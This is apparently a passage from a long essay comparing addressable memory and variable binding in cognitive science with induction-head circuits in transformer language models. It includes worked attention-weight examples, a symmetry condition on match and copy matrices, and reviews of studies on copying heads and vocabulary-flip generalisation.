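Multiplying this grid by the vector for agent gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice John's vector. The arithmetic is the same as in Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, with the variable as the key and the instance as the value, so this is a content-addressable lookup. The grid can hold more bindings without interference as long as the variables' vectors are at right angles. Marcus stresses that a tensor product only represents the binding, and that the system needs further machinery to operate on what it has bound.

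Another scheme uses timing to bind values to variables. To represent Sam selling a book, the units for "Sam" and "agent of selling" fire in the same rhythm, while the units for "book" and "object of selling" fire together in a different phase. Marcus describes this as having registers in time instead of space. He accepts that the scheme binds values to variables, but doubts that it can hold enough bindings or keep them permanently. The brain could probably keep fewer than ten phases apart, while people remember perhaps millions of facts about who did what to whom.

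### Gallistel and King's argument

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and King argue that cognition needs an addressable read/write memory. Gallistel gives much of the argument again in two later works, Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, and Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals have to combine new information with old. A foraging desert ant keeps track of its position by adding each displacement to the sum of all the earlier ones.
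2. Something must carry this sum forward in time without loss. If it shrank while the ant stood still, the ant's brain would represent the ant as getting closer to the nest.
3. Several computations use the same stored value. When the ant finds food, it copies its current position into another memory location, and it also inverts the position to set a course for home.
4. An animal can't foresee all the uses of a fact when it stores it. Gallistel's human example is a parent whose spouse asks whether they have time to stop at the cleaners before fetching the children. The parent has to put together remembered distances, driving times and waiting times that nobody stored for this purpose.
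5. Memory must therefore hold information in a form that later computations can read, and it must store their results for further use. A computer's memory register does this with two parts, an address that gives the machine access and a coding part that holds the information.
6. Associations between neurons can't do this job, because nobody has proposed how a pattern of associations could specify a quantity such as the length of an interval.

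The ant's sum also shows why a value needs an address. Suppose the stored position is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the nest, and the ant then walks 2 metres east. The ant's brain has to retrieve (3, 4), add (2, 0) and store (5, 4). It can't find the old position by searching for (3, 4), because that is the value it is trying to retrieve. It needs a cue that stays the same when the value changes, such as an address.

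Gallistel and King also call for indirect addressing, in which one memory location holds the address of another. If slot 7 contains the number 12, a program can read slot 7 and then fetch the value in slot 12. Changing the number in slot 7 makes the same program fetch a different value. A program can also work through a long series of values by computing one address after another.

In the critical poster *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, Nagle, Stevensen and Ball describe the memory in the book as one that keeps each piece of information isolated under an address and returns it unaltered. They add that such a memory "is not content-addressable". This is their interpretation, and the six steps do not imply it. The steps rule out a memory that can be searched only by the value itself, and one whose links carry no values. The memory could still find a value either by going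 to a numbered place or by looking for a matching label.

Gallistel's own comparisons also involve memory without numbered addresses. He says that computation needs something equivalent to the tape of a Turing machine, which has none. He also compares the address part of a register to the stretches of DNA that control when a cell reads a gene, and the coding part to the gene's instructions for building a protein. Proteins find these control regions by recognising and binding to them, not by counting along the chromosome, so the address is itself stored content that something else matches. In the terms of the earlier sections, the address is a key and the coding part is its value. So Gallistel argues that associative memory is insufficient, but his argument gives no reason to reject every memory that retrieves by matching.

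### Looking up a variable by name

Classical computing has an example of variables without location-addressed lookup. Early versions of Lisp, the language Newell singled out, kept the values of variables in an association list, which is a series of name-value pairs. To find the value of x, the program starts at the front, compares x with each name in turn, and returns the value from the first pair that matches.

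Take a list with three entries, in which x has the value "dax", y has "wug" and z has "fep". A program can give x a new value by placing another pair at the front:

| Step | The list, front first | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (x, dax) (y, wug) (z, fep) | dax | wug |
| Add a new pair for x | (x, zup) (x, dax) (y, wug) (z, fep) | zup | wug |
| Remove the new pair | (x, dax) (y, wug) (z, fep) | dax | wug |
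| Overwrite the value of y | (x, dax) (y, dax) (z, fep) | dax | dax |

In the second row, the search for x stops at the new pair and never reaches the old one. Programs add such a pair when a procedure needs its own temporary x, then remove it at the end to bring the old value back. The pair for y has moved from second place to third, but the program still finds it because it searches for the name. A program that read the second slot instead would now get "dax", the old value of x.

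In the last row, the program has overwritten a value in place, so x and y now have the same value. A search still finds the right variable because it compares only names. In an ordinary content-addressable memory, overwriting an item can change whether a search finds it. Here, overwriting a value doesn't affect the search because the value is only the payload.

The list can provide indirection too. If the program adds the pair (p, x), looking up p gives "x", and looking up "x" gives "dax". The name "x" is the value in the first lookup and the cue in the second. Changing the pair to (p, z) makes the same two steps return "fep".

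The list usually sits in a location-addressed computer, which follows a numbered address from each pair to the next, but the same list could sit in a memory chip that compares all the names at once. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often replace a variable's name with a fixed position in memory, so the finished program doesn't have to search. The variable works the same way whether or not the program searches for its name. This is the distinction Fodor and Pylyshyn draw between a system's architecture and its implementation.

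Production systems, which Newell championed as models of thought, rely on matching even more heavily. They consist of if–then rules and a working memory of current facts and goals. A rule applies when its conditions match something in working memory, wherever it is stored. For example, a rule with variables ?a and ?b might read: if the goal is to find what follows ?a, and there is a fact of the form "?a comes before ?b", then answer ?b. Suppose working memory contains the facts "dax comes before wug" and "wug comes before fep". If the goal is to find what follows "dax", the rule binds ?a to "dax" and ?b to "wug" and answers "wug". If the goal is to find what follows "wug", the same rule answers "fep".

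Both occurrences of ?a must match the same word, but it can be any word. So the rule meets the renaming condition, provided that "comes before" and the other fixed terms keep their meaning. The rule finds its facts by content and still treats all the words alike, and nobody doubts that it uses variables.

### Food caches and an associative memory

Western scrub jays, which hide thousands of food stores in the wild, are a central case for Gallistel because they remember many separate facts about each store and use them flexibly. In laboratory experiments, they return to the right trays and avoid food they have learned is perishable, even if they learned this only after hiding it.

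Nagle and colleagues argue that a correlation matrix memory can handle this kind of task. Their version of Kohonen's memory stores binary patterns by adding to the cells of a grid, and uses a threshold to make what it retrieves binary again. The model stores a link between each tray's features and the value of the food in it, and they report that it makes appropriate choices.

They give no figures, and they were still extending the model to birds that learn something new after hiding the food. Without that extension, the model doesn't answer the hardest part of Gallistel and King's challenge. Suppose a bird hides worms in trays A and C and nuts in tray B, and the memory stores "good" for all three. If the bird then learns that worms go bad, it can't tell from memory which trays to avoid, because the memory holds only the food's value, not its type.

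Two lookups would solve this. The first would find the type of food in a tray, and the second would find that type's value. To learn that worms go bad, the bird would need to change only the link between "worms" and "good", and the next lookup of A or C would return the new value. This is indirection, and a pattern-matching memory could provide it. But a memory that only adds to its cells would link "worms" to both "good" and "bad" and return both, so it would need a way to erase the old link or favour the newer one.

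In *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of the book, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini disputes a different step. He accepts that many cognitive functions need a read/write memory, though not necessarily a digital one. But he argues that neuroscience can accommodate such a memory, noting that Gallistel and King themselves mention two candidates: activity that keeps circulating among neurons and changes in the strength of connections. He also objects to their claim that the lack of an addressable memory leaves variable binding an unsolved problem for neural networks. Digital computers can bind variables, and he regards them as a very specialised kind of neural network.

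This last point shows that some networks can bind variables, which Marcus also accepts, but not how brains do it. Gallistel complains that nobody has explained how connections between neurons store quantities, and the example of digital computers doesn't answer this complaint about brains. Piccinini and Gallistel disagree about what could physically store a value for a later computation to read, and neither side's case depends on whether the memory is location-addressed.

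### Pointers in a model of the prefrontal cortex

Trenton Kriete, David Noelle, Jonathan Cohen and Randall O'Reilly proposed a biological form of indirection in *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2013). In their computer model, the prefrontal cortex, which helps keep information in mind, contains separate groups of neurons that can each hold an item. The basal ganglia act as gates that control when a group takes in something new and when it passes on what it holds.

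In this model, one group can hold a pattern that refers to another group instead of holding the item itself. To answer a question about the agent of a sentence, for example, the model reads the pattern associated with the agent role. This pattern makes the basal ganglia open the gate of the group it refers to, which then releases the word it holds. The mechanism that follows the reference doesn't have to learn separately about every word that might be the agent. Kriete and colleagues found that this let the model generalise well beyond the combinations of words and roles seen in training.

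Their pointer does use location-addressed lookup, because it selects a group of neurons without inspecting what the group holds. They present the model as an approximation to symbol processing that has some of the limits people have. The model shows that indirection by location is possible with plausible neural parts, but not that it is necessary, since the association list achieves indirection by name.

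### Five requirements

Taken together, these authors require five things of a system with variables.

| Requirement | Authors | What the system must do | Does it need location addressing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform operation | Fodor and Pylyshyn; Marcus | Apply the same operation to every item of the right form, including new ones | No. A rule can apply to whatever a search returns |
| Separation of variable from value | Marcus | Represent the variable in a way that doesn't depend on its current value | No. A name will do, if the search ignores the value |
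| Rebinding | Newell; Marcus | Give an existing variable a new value quickly | No, but the new value has to replace or take priority over the old one |
| Access on demand | Gallistel and King; Newell | Let later computations read a stored value, including for purposes nobody foresaw | No. A computation needs a cue that leads to the value, such as a name |
| Indirection | Gallistel and King; Kriete and colleagues | Store a reference to a value, and allow the reference to change | No. The reference can be a name or a location |

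The first requirement applies to operations, and the other four limit the kinds of memory those operations can use. The second excludes memories that can return only what they matched, such as a Hopfield network that stores single items. It allows the key-value memories that Gershman and colleagues describe.

Location addressing makes some of the requirements easier to meet. Two numbered slots can't be mistaken for each other, whereas a memory that matches by similarity needs names different enough to keep their values from blending. Writing to a slot replaces the old value, while a memory that searches by name may contain two entries for x and need a rule for choosing between them. Numbered addresses also have an order, so a program can add one to an address to reach the next item. Names have no such order unless the system gives them one, for instance by storing with each item the name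 of the next one.

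## The induction circuit, read from its weights

The induction circuit keeps tokens in order by recording, at every position, which token came just before.

### Four steps

In the example text "a b c a", each letter is one token, and the model has to predict what follows the second "a".

1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. From the second position it attends to "a", from the third to "b" and from the fourth to "c".
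2. It writes a record of the token it finds. The second position now holds its own token, "b", and a record that "a" came before.
3. At the last position, the induction head makes a query from the current token, "a", and compares it with the records. The record at the second position matches.
4. The induction head copies the token at that position, "b", which raises the model's score for "b" as the next token.

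The steps differ in what they are blind to.

| Step | What it is blind to | What would end the blindness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look one place back | All stored content | Attention that depends on the tokens, for example by skipping commas |
| 2. Record the token found there | Which token it is | Fainter records of some tokens |
| 3. Match the current token with the records | Which token matches, but not whether two tokens are the same | Stronger matches for some tokens, or partial matches between related ones |
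| 4. Copy the token at the match | What the payload is | Stronger copying of some tokens |

Only the matching step is a content-addressable lookup, and it limits how blind the circuit as a whole can be.

The match doesn't depend on the payload, though. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call information about the attended token itself "quite irrelevant" to where the induction head attends, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If "d" replaces "b" in the example, the record at the second position is still "a", so the head finds the same place and copies "d". The association list behaved the same way when a program overwrote a value. But in the induction circuit every token is both a payload and a name to search by. "b" is the payload at the second position, and a later search for "b" can find "c".

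Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, write the whole circuit as one formula:

output = Σ wₛ xₛ, with weights w = softmax(x_Lᵀ W xₛ₋₁)

Here x_L is the current token, xₛ is the token at an earlier position s, and xₛ₋₁ is the token just before xₛ. The matrix W determines which tokens count as a match. If the current token has occurred several times before, the tokens that followed those occurrences get equal weight. In "a b a c a", "b" and "c" each get about half of the attention.

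Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer can approximate this formula as closely as desired. In their construction, the first layer's query and key matrices contain only zeros, so its attention depends not on the tokens but only on a penalty p for each additional place back. With p = 5, the previous token gets over 99 per cent of the weight. In the second layer the penalty is zero, so attention depends only on the match. The error shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵖ, regardless of text length.

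The proof shows that the circuit can keep position and content in separate layers, but it doesn't show that trained models do. The formula allows any matrix W, including one that matches "Mr" with "Mrs" or matches rare words only weakly. A head can therefore fit this definition of an induction head without treating all tokens alike.

### The numbers for one short text

Suppose the embeddings of "a", "b" and "c" are orthonormal, so each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, and suppose the induction head multiplies each dot product by 5, its match strength. At the end of "a b c a", the record of "a" at the second position scores 5. The other two records score 0, and so does the first position, which has no record. Since e⁵ is about 148, the second position gets 148/151 of the attention weight, or about 0.98.

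If the embeddings of "a" and "b" have a dot product of 0.6, as those of two related words might, the record of "b" scores 3.

| Position | Token | Record | Score, orthonormal | Weight | Score, "a" and "b" similar | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | b | a | 5 | 0.980 | 5 | 0.870 |
| 3 | c | b | 0 | 0.007 | 3 | 0.118 |
| 4 | a | c | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.006 |

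The weight on the correct position falls from 0.98 to 0.87, and "c" receives 0.12 because it follows a token that resembles "a". Swapping the names "a" and "c" gives the text "c b a c". No other token resembles "c", so the weight on the correct position returns to 0.98. The weights differ even though one text is a renaming of the other, so the lookup now depends on which tokens are involved.

A higher match strength reduces this effect. With a strength of 10 instead of 5, the two records score 10 and 6, and the weight on the correct position returns to 0.98. Longer texts also require a higher match strength. Against 1,000 mismatched positions that each score 0, a match that scores 5 gets only 13 per cent of the weight, while one that scores 12 gets over 99 per cent.

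### A condition for treating all tokens alike

The example suggests what the weights would have to be like for the circuit to meet the renaming condition. Let M be a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row i and column j is the match score when the current token is i and the record is of j, so M covers steps 2 and 3 together. Let C be a matrix of the same size for step 4. Its entry in row k and column j is the amount by which attending to token j raises the score of k as the next token. If step 1 depends only on position, it is sufficient that

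M = αI + βJ and C = γI + δJ

where α, β, γ and δ are constants, I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J is a matrix of ones. In each matrix, then, all the diagonal entries are equal, and so are all the entries off the diagonal.

This is enough because a consistent renaming preserves the pattern of repeats. Each record therefore gets the same score as before, α + β for a match and β for a mismatch, and softmax turns these scores into the same weights. In step 4, a token's score is γ times the total weight on the positions that hold it, plus δ, so each new name gets the same score as the old name it replaces.

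In the orthonormal example, M is 5I, which has the right form. When only "a" and "b" are similar, the rows of M are (5, 3, 0), (3, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5). The off-diagonal entries are unequal, so the guarantee no longer applies. If every pair of tokens had a dot product of 0.6, M would be 2I + 3J, which again has the right form. The circuit would then treat all tokens alike but still be imprecise, because the correct position would get a weight of only 0.78 under every renaming.

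The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. For instance, adding a constant to a whole column of C raises the scores of all next tokens equally whenever the head attends to that column's token, and the final softmax cancels this out.

Real heads can only approximate this form. In many small language models, queries and keys have 64 entries, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At most 64 vectors with 64 entries can be at right angles to each other, and at most 65 can all have the same dot product with each other, so the tokens' vectors must overlap unequally. If they were random unit vectors, the dot product of two tokens would typically be about 0.125, but that of a token and its nearest neighbour would be about 0.5. An induction head therefore depends on a high match strength and on close neighbours rarely appearing in the same text.

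### How researchers identify induction heads

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had described the circuit in an earlier paper on models made only of attention layers. For their 2022 study of 34 models, they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens. It has to show two properties:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern continued.
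- Copying: the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures prefix matching by repeating a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaging the attention to the correct earlier positions. The copying score compares how much the head raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises those of the other tokens in the sample. Each score is averaged over ten examples, so it covers at most 250 different tokens, and the most common and least common tokens are excluded. A high score shows that the circuit works for arbitrary tokens of middling frequency, but not that it works equally well for all of them. The paper states that the rule applies regardless of what A and B are, though a footnote says that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

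Olsson and colleagues also examine the weights directly, using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. To measure copying, they divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. To measure matching, they add up the eigenvalues of the part of the induction head's query-key computation that reads what previous-token heads have written. In their small attention-only models, both measures agree well with the behavioural scores.

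Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of matching and copying, but they don't establish the condition on M and C. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so it doesn't show how evenly those entries are spread across tokens. In a vocabulary of four tokens, match strengths of 5, 5, 5 and 5 give the same sum as 20, 0, 0 and 0, and neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue, but the second matches only one token. Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that every token raises its own score. The matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own score. A direct test would compare the diagonal entries with each other, and then the entries off the diagonal.

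Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a more demanding check in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group trained two-layer attention-only models, replaced the attention of individual heads with an idealised version, and measured how much of the prediction quality lost by removing a head the replacement recovered. For the first head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss, so that head selects almost purely by position.

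The replacement for the induction head attended only to exact matches and to the first token of the text. It recovered about 65 per cent of the head's usefulness, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 per cent. About a quarter therefore came from something other than exact matching. Scherlis doesn't identify what, but he mentions that the head's copying extends to some tokens with similar meanings.

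Larger models depart further from exact matching. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that all meet their definition of an induction head. One copies repeated text literally. Another helps with translation by attending to the word in an earlier version of the text, in a different language, that corresponds to the word that should come next. A third works on lists such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. On random tokens, the three heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, in that order, so the literal copier scored lowest.

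A head can therefore score high on random tokens and still match "June" to "July" in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues suggest two explanations. The head may do a more general kind of matching, which amounts to literal copying when the text repeats exactly. Or it may copy literally when it reads the embeddings directly and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added. In the second case, the matrix M could have the right form for the direct route from the embeddings but describe only part of what the head does. The researchers could not tell from the weights which explanation was right, because they had no way to reverse engineer induction heads in models that also have feed-forward layers, which transform each position's vector separately.

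### Passing a position instead of a token

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. In programming, the term means calculating one memory address from another.

In "a b c a", the earlier head attends from the last position to the first "a" and copies its position embedding, which marks place 1. It doesn't copy the token, since the last position already has an "a". The induction head turns the copied position embedding into the embedding for place 2 and uses the result as its query, so it attends to "b" and copies it.

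The calculation is easiest to picture if positions are points on a circle, each 10 degrees further round than the last, so that position 1 is at 10 degrees and position 2 is at 20. Rotating by 10 degrees moves any position to the next one, so a single matrix can do this for all positions.

This version reverses the order of the two kinds of lookup, so the first head searches by content and the second selects by location. The condition on M applies to the first head, which has to find an earlier copy of the current token, whatever that token is. The first head passes on the position of that copy, and the induction head can then select the next position without using the content there. The position works much like the stored address in Gallistel and King's indirect addressing, since the model retrieves it, changes it and then uses it to reach a value.

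Both mechanisms make the same predictions, so a model's output alone doesn't show which one it uses. Pointer arithmetic requires the residual stream to contain position embeddings that the first head can copy. Olsson and colleagues' models don't have them there, and neither do models with rotary embeddings.

### How training fills in the matrices

Whether a trained head treats all tokens alike depends on its training data. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied this in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), using artificial sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters followed one another as often as they do in Shakespeare. But within each sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, which the researchers drew at random for that sequence. A model could predict these successors only by looking back at what had followed the trigger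 earlier in the sequence.

In one version of the task, the triggers were the same in every sequence, and in another they varied. A two-layer transformer predicted the successors with over 99 per cent accuracy for fixed triggers and 95 per cent for varying ones. A one-layer transformer reached about 55 per cent.

The two versions produced different induction heads. After training with fixed triggers such as "a" and "t", the head mainly attended to characters that had followed those triggers and was inactive for other repeated characters. After training with varying triggers, it responded to any repeated character. The head trained on fixed triggers depends on which character is the cue but not on which character follows it, like the program that looks for "Name:" on a form.

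To find where this difference lies in the weights, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model and froze its embeddings as random 128-dimensional vectors, which are nearly orthonormal. Each relevant matrix can then store separate associations as a sum of grids like the one in Smolensky's tensor product.

- The previous-token head's matrix links position 2 to position 1, position 3 to position 2, and so on.
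- The induction head's match matrix links "a" to the record of "a", "b" to the record of "b", and so on, but only for characters that can be triggers.
- Its output matrix links each character at the attended position to the same character as a prediction.

The record of a character is a transformed copy of its embedding, nearly at right angles to the original. This lets the head distinguish a position that holds "a" from one that comes after "a". With fixed triggers, the diagonal of the match matrix M would be zero except at the entries for those triggers. For a character with a zero entry, each of the four positions in "a b c a" would get an attention weight of 0.25.

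The three matrices form in the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them. The output matrix can learn to copy while attention is still spread evenly, because the correct successor is certain to be somewhere in the earlier text. The match matrix can then learn which positions to copy from, and the previous-token head forms last.

Bietti and colleagues also calculate the effect of a single training step on the match matrix M in an idealised case, where every character is equally likely to be a trigger or a successor. After that step, a character's score with its own record is at least of the order of 1/T, where T is the length of the sequence. Its score with any other record is at most of the order of T/N, where N is the size of the vocabulary. If N is large enough, M is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, because the data are symmetric and training therefore affects every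 character in the same way.

The result requires a vocabulary much larger than the square of the sequence length, whereas the experiments used 65 characters and sequences of 256. The bound is crude, as Bietti and colleagues acknowledge for one of its terms, and the trained matrices still largely matched the theory. When the triggers varied, the diagonal dominated in all three matrices, but it was uneven in the match matrix. Capital letters are less common than lower-case ones in Shakespeare, so they had served as triggers less often and their entries were weaker. The diagonal of the output matrix was nearly uniform, consistent with all characters being equally likely as successors.

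The copying step reflected its training data in the same way. When the successors in training followed ordinary Shakespearean frequencies, the model was less accurate on unusual successors in testing. Training on evenly distributed successors worked well for both ordinary and unusual ones.

Uneven strengths weaken the circuit for some tokens without stopping it. Suppose the match strength is 5 for "a" but only 2 for "Q". At the end of "Q b c Q", the correct position would get a weight of 0.71, instead of the 0.98 it would get with a strength of 5. The main accuracy measure Bietti and colleagues use for individual matrices would not show this, because it counts a token as learned if its strongest association is the correct one, however weak.

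An even match matrix wouldn't make the whole model content-independent, because the feed-forward layer learned general frequencies, such as how often "u" follows "q", and added predictions based on them to those of the induction head. When the two disagreed, the model's output often followed the induction head. Results were similar in a more realistic version with trained embeddings and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. With four heads per layer, however, several heads shared the induction behaviour, so no single match matrix described it.

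### A rule or a table?

If the match matrix is a sum of entries such as "a to a" and "b to b", it may seem more like a lookup table than a general rule. Marcus's table of numbers and names covers only the cases someone put in it, and the head trained on fixed triggers has the same limitation.

Unlike that table, the match matrix stores no answers, only the information that each token matches itself. For a vocabulary of 65 characters, the match and output matrices together need 130 entries, while a table of which character follows which would need 4,225, one for every possible pair. The circuit can still continue any of these pairs, including those that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore claim that induction heads don't memorise a fixed table of statistics. They argue that the circuit largely separates A from B, so it can apply to new combinations.

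Marcus's test was whether a system generalises to new items, not just to new combinations of familiar tokens. Here, the answer depends on the embeddings. Adding the associations for a complete set of orthonormal vectors, one for each dimension of the space, gives exactly the identity matrix, so a table that covers every dimension is the same matrix as the rule. This matrix maps every vector to itself, including those of tokens that were never in the training data.

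If it doesn't, a new token is only partly covered. Suppose a model has learned equally strong associations for 65 orthonormal vectors in a space of 128 dimensions, the sizes in Bietti and colleagues' experiments. A new token with a random vector would match itself with about half (65/128) of the full strength. If its vector were orthogonal to all 65, it would not match itself at all. Marcus's network failed on the last digit for the same reason.

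The learned associations apply to a new token only because its vector overlaps with those of familiar tokens. The same overlap gave "c" a weight of 0.12 in the example with "a" and "b". Overlapping embeddings therefore extend what the head learns about one token to others, but they also produce partial matches between different tokens. If the embeddings are orthonormal, the head never confuses two tokens, but it has to learn every match separately.

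## Behavioural tests with swapped and random vocabularies

A large model's weights are hard to interpret, but researchers can still give the model unfamiliar items and check its answers. If it handles them as well as familiar ones, it probably applies the same operation to both. But the answers alone don't show how it found each item. After "dax wug fep dax", for example, a model could get the right answer, "wug", by copying either the item two places back or the item that followed the earlier "dax". Both methods would still work if every word were consistently renamed.

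Tests also differ in how new their items are. Some put familiar tokens in new combinations. Others teach a model a task with one set of familiar tokens and test it with another. The most demanding tests use tokens that never occurred in training.

### Repeating random tokens

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) use a simple form of the test that Olsson and colleagues use to define induction heads. Godey and Artzi repeat a sequence of random tokens once and measure how well the model predicts the second half, which it can do only by copying from the first. They also give each attention head an induction score, which is essentially the prefix-matching score from Olsson and colleagues' test.

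A model may have memorised that "Potter" often follows "Harry", but this doesn't help with the test because random tokens rarely form such pairs. Olsson and colleagues also wanted to exclude heads that attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, whether or not it has followed the current token before. After "the", for example, such a head might attend to all the earlier nouns. This can look like induction in ordinary text, but random tokens have no plausible continuations.

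The test does not show what counts as a match, since a head that matches "June" to "July" in ordinary text can still score high. It also does not show how many tokens the head compares. In a random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, the size Godey and Artzi use, the chance that any token occurs twice is about 4 per cent. Almost every token in the second half therefore has exactly one earlier match, so a head that compares only the current token finds the same place as one that compares the last three. Olsson and colleagues often observed heads that approximately match several preceding tokens.

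A head could pass without comparing tokens. If the repeated sequence has 64 tokens, the correct target is always 63 places back, so a head that always attends 63 places back would get a perfect score. Varying the length rules out a fixed distance, but a model could still infer the distance from the first few repeated tokens and use it for the rest. Repeating pairs of tokens in a shuffled order would be a better control, since the distance would change from pair to pair.

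The induction score measures only where a head attends. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but make the model less likely to predict it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on attention alone because an earlier pruning study had found copying ability spread across nearly all heads. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but its count may include heads that suppress repetition.

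Random tokens also test only literal copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words and help to translate them. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly. A random sequence has no meaning to paraphrase, so a model has to copy it token by token.

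### A separate head for copying

Godey and Artzi's main proposal is to give a language model a special output head for copying. It works in three steps:

1. The head gives each position so far a weight by matching queries with keys, as an attention head does.
2. It adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token, which gives a probability for each token in the text.
3. The model mixes these probabilities with its ordinary prediction, in a proportion that it learns to adjust at each position.

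Suppose two positions holding "wug" get weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a position holding "fep" gets 0.2. The copying head then gives "wug" a probability of 0.8. If the ordinary prediction gives "wug" 0.1 and the copying head makes up 60 per cent of the mixture, the final probability is 0.52.

The second step treats all tokens exactly alike, because the head takes the tokens directly from the text, without a learned matrix to translate them. This corresponds to a perfect copying matrix in the matrix condition on the induction circuit. The first step still uses learned queries and keys, so the head may find some tokens more easily than others.

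In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the copying head improved performance on the random-sequence test, while the rest of the model developed fewer induction heads. On 128-token sequences, models with a copying head had 4 induction heads (those scoring above 0.3) out of 768 attention heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. When the attention layers could reach the whole text, models with a copying head predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length.

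The ordinary models got worse as the distance grew. At 2,048 tokens, one of them had an average loss of 13.8, although it had trained on texts twice as long. Guessing at random from its vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the model typically gave that token a probability of about one in a million. A model can therefore have over a dozen heads that act as induction heads on short sequences and still fail to copy from far away.

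Godey and Artzi conclude that the copying head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. The count of induction heads depends on the threshold of 0.3 and leaves out the copying head, which does much the same job as an induction head. Even so, good performance on the test can't be evidence of any particular number of induction heads or of the standard circuit.

Another of their experiments suggests that part of the difficulty of copying is producing the token rather than finding it. Each sequence repeated one random symbol, so any earlier position held the right answer. With about 512,000 possible symbols, an ordinary model with 135 million parameters reached only 34 per cent accuracy, while a model with a copying head solved the task at every vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi blame the ordinary output layer, which compresses a training signal with one entry per symbol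 into 576 numbers. The copying head did not improve models that read single bytes, which supports this explanation because their vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the dimension of their internal vectors.

### Flipping the vocabulary

An older set of experiments, by Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, tested whether a model can learn a rule that doesn't refer to particular inputs. "Map any input to itself" is such a rule, whereas "map a to a and b to b" is not. They trained T5-base, a Google language model from 2020, on four tasks with sequences of single letters:

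- Copying or reversing: write the sequence forwards or backwards, depending on an instruction word at the start.
- Copy or reverse detection: decide whether the second half of a sequence copies or reverses the first half.
- Palindrome detection: decide whether a sequence reads the same in both directions.
- Repetition detection: decide whether any letter occurs more than once.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues used two sets of ten letters. In the zero-shot setting, they trained T5 on one set and tested it on the other. In the flipped setting, each of a task's two classes had its own set of letters during training, and the classes swapped sets in the test. Some versions of this setting also included counter-examples, which were training examples that used the other class's letters.

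| Task | Class | Zero-shot | Flipped, no counter-examples | Flipped, 1% counter-examples | Flipped, 10% counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or reversing | Copy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Reverse | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy or reverse detection | Copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Reverse | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Palindrome detection | Palindrome | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
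| | Not a palindrome | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Repetition detection | Repetition | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | No repetition | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The accuracies near zero result from learning which letters go with each answer, rather than from a complete inability to learn the rules. Suppose that in training, all sequences with a repeated letter use the letters a to j and all sequences without one use k to t, so "a b a" is a "yes" and "k l m" is a "no". Two rules fit these examples perfectly. One looks for a repeated letter, and the other only checks which set the letters come from. For the test item "k l k", the first rule gives the correct answer, "yes", but the second gives "no".

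A model that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. T5 was right in at most 10 per cent of cases on the three detection tasks, so it must have been relying on the letters quite consistently. In the zero-shot setting, where the letters did not predict the answer, the same model scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on these tasks. It could learn to detect palindromes and repetitions in a way that generalised to other letters, but it learned the shortcut when one was available. Bietti and colleagues' induction heads likewise became specific to certain characters when the training data allowed it.

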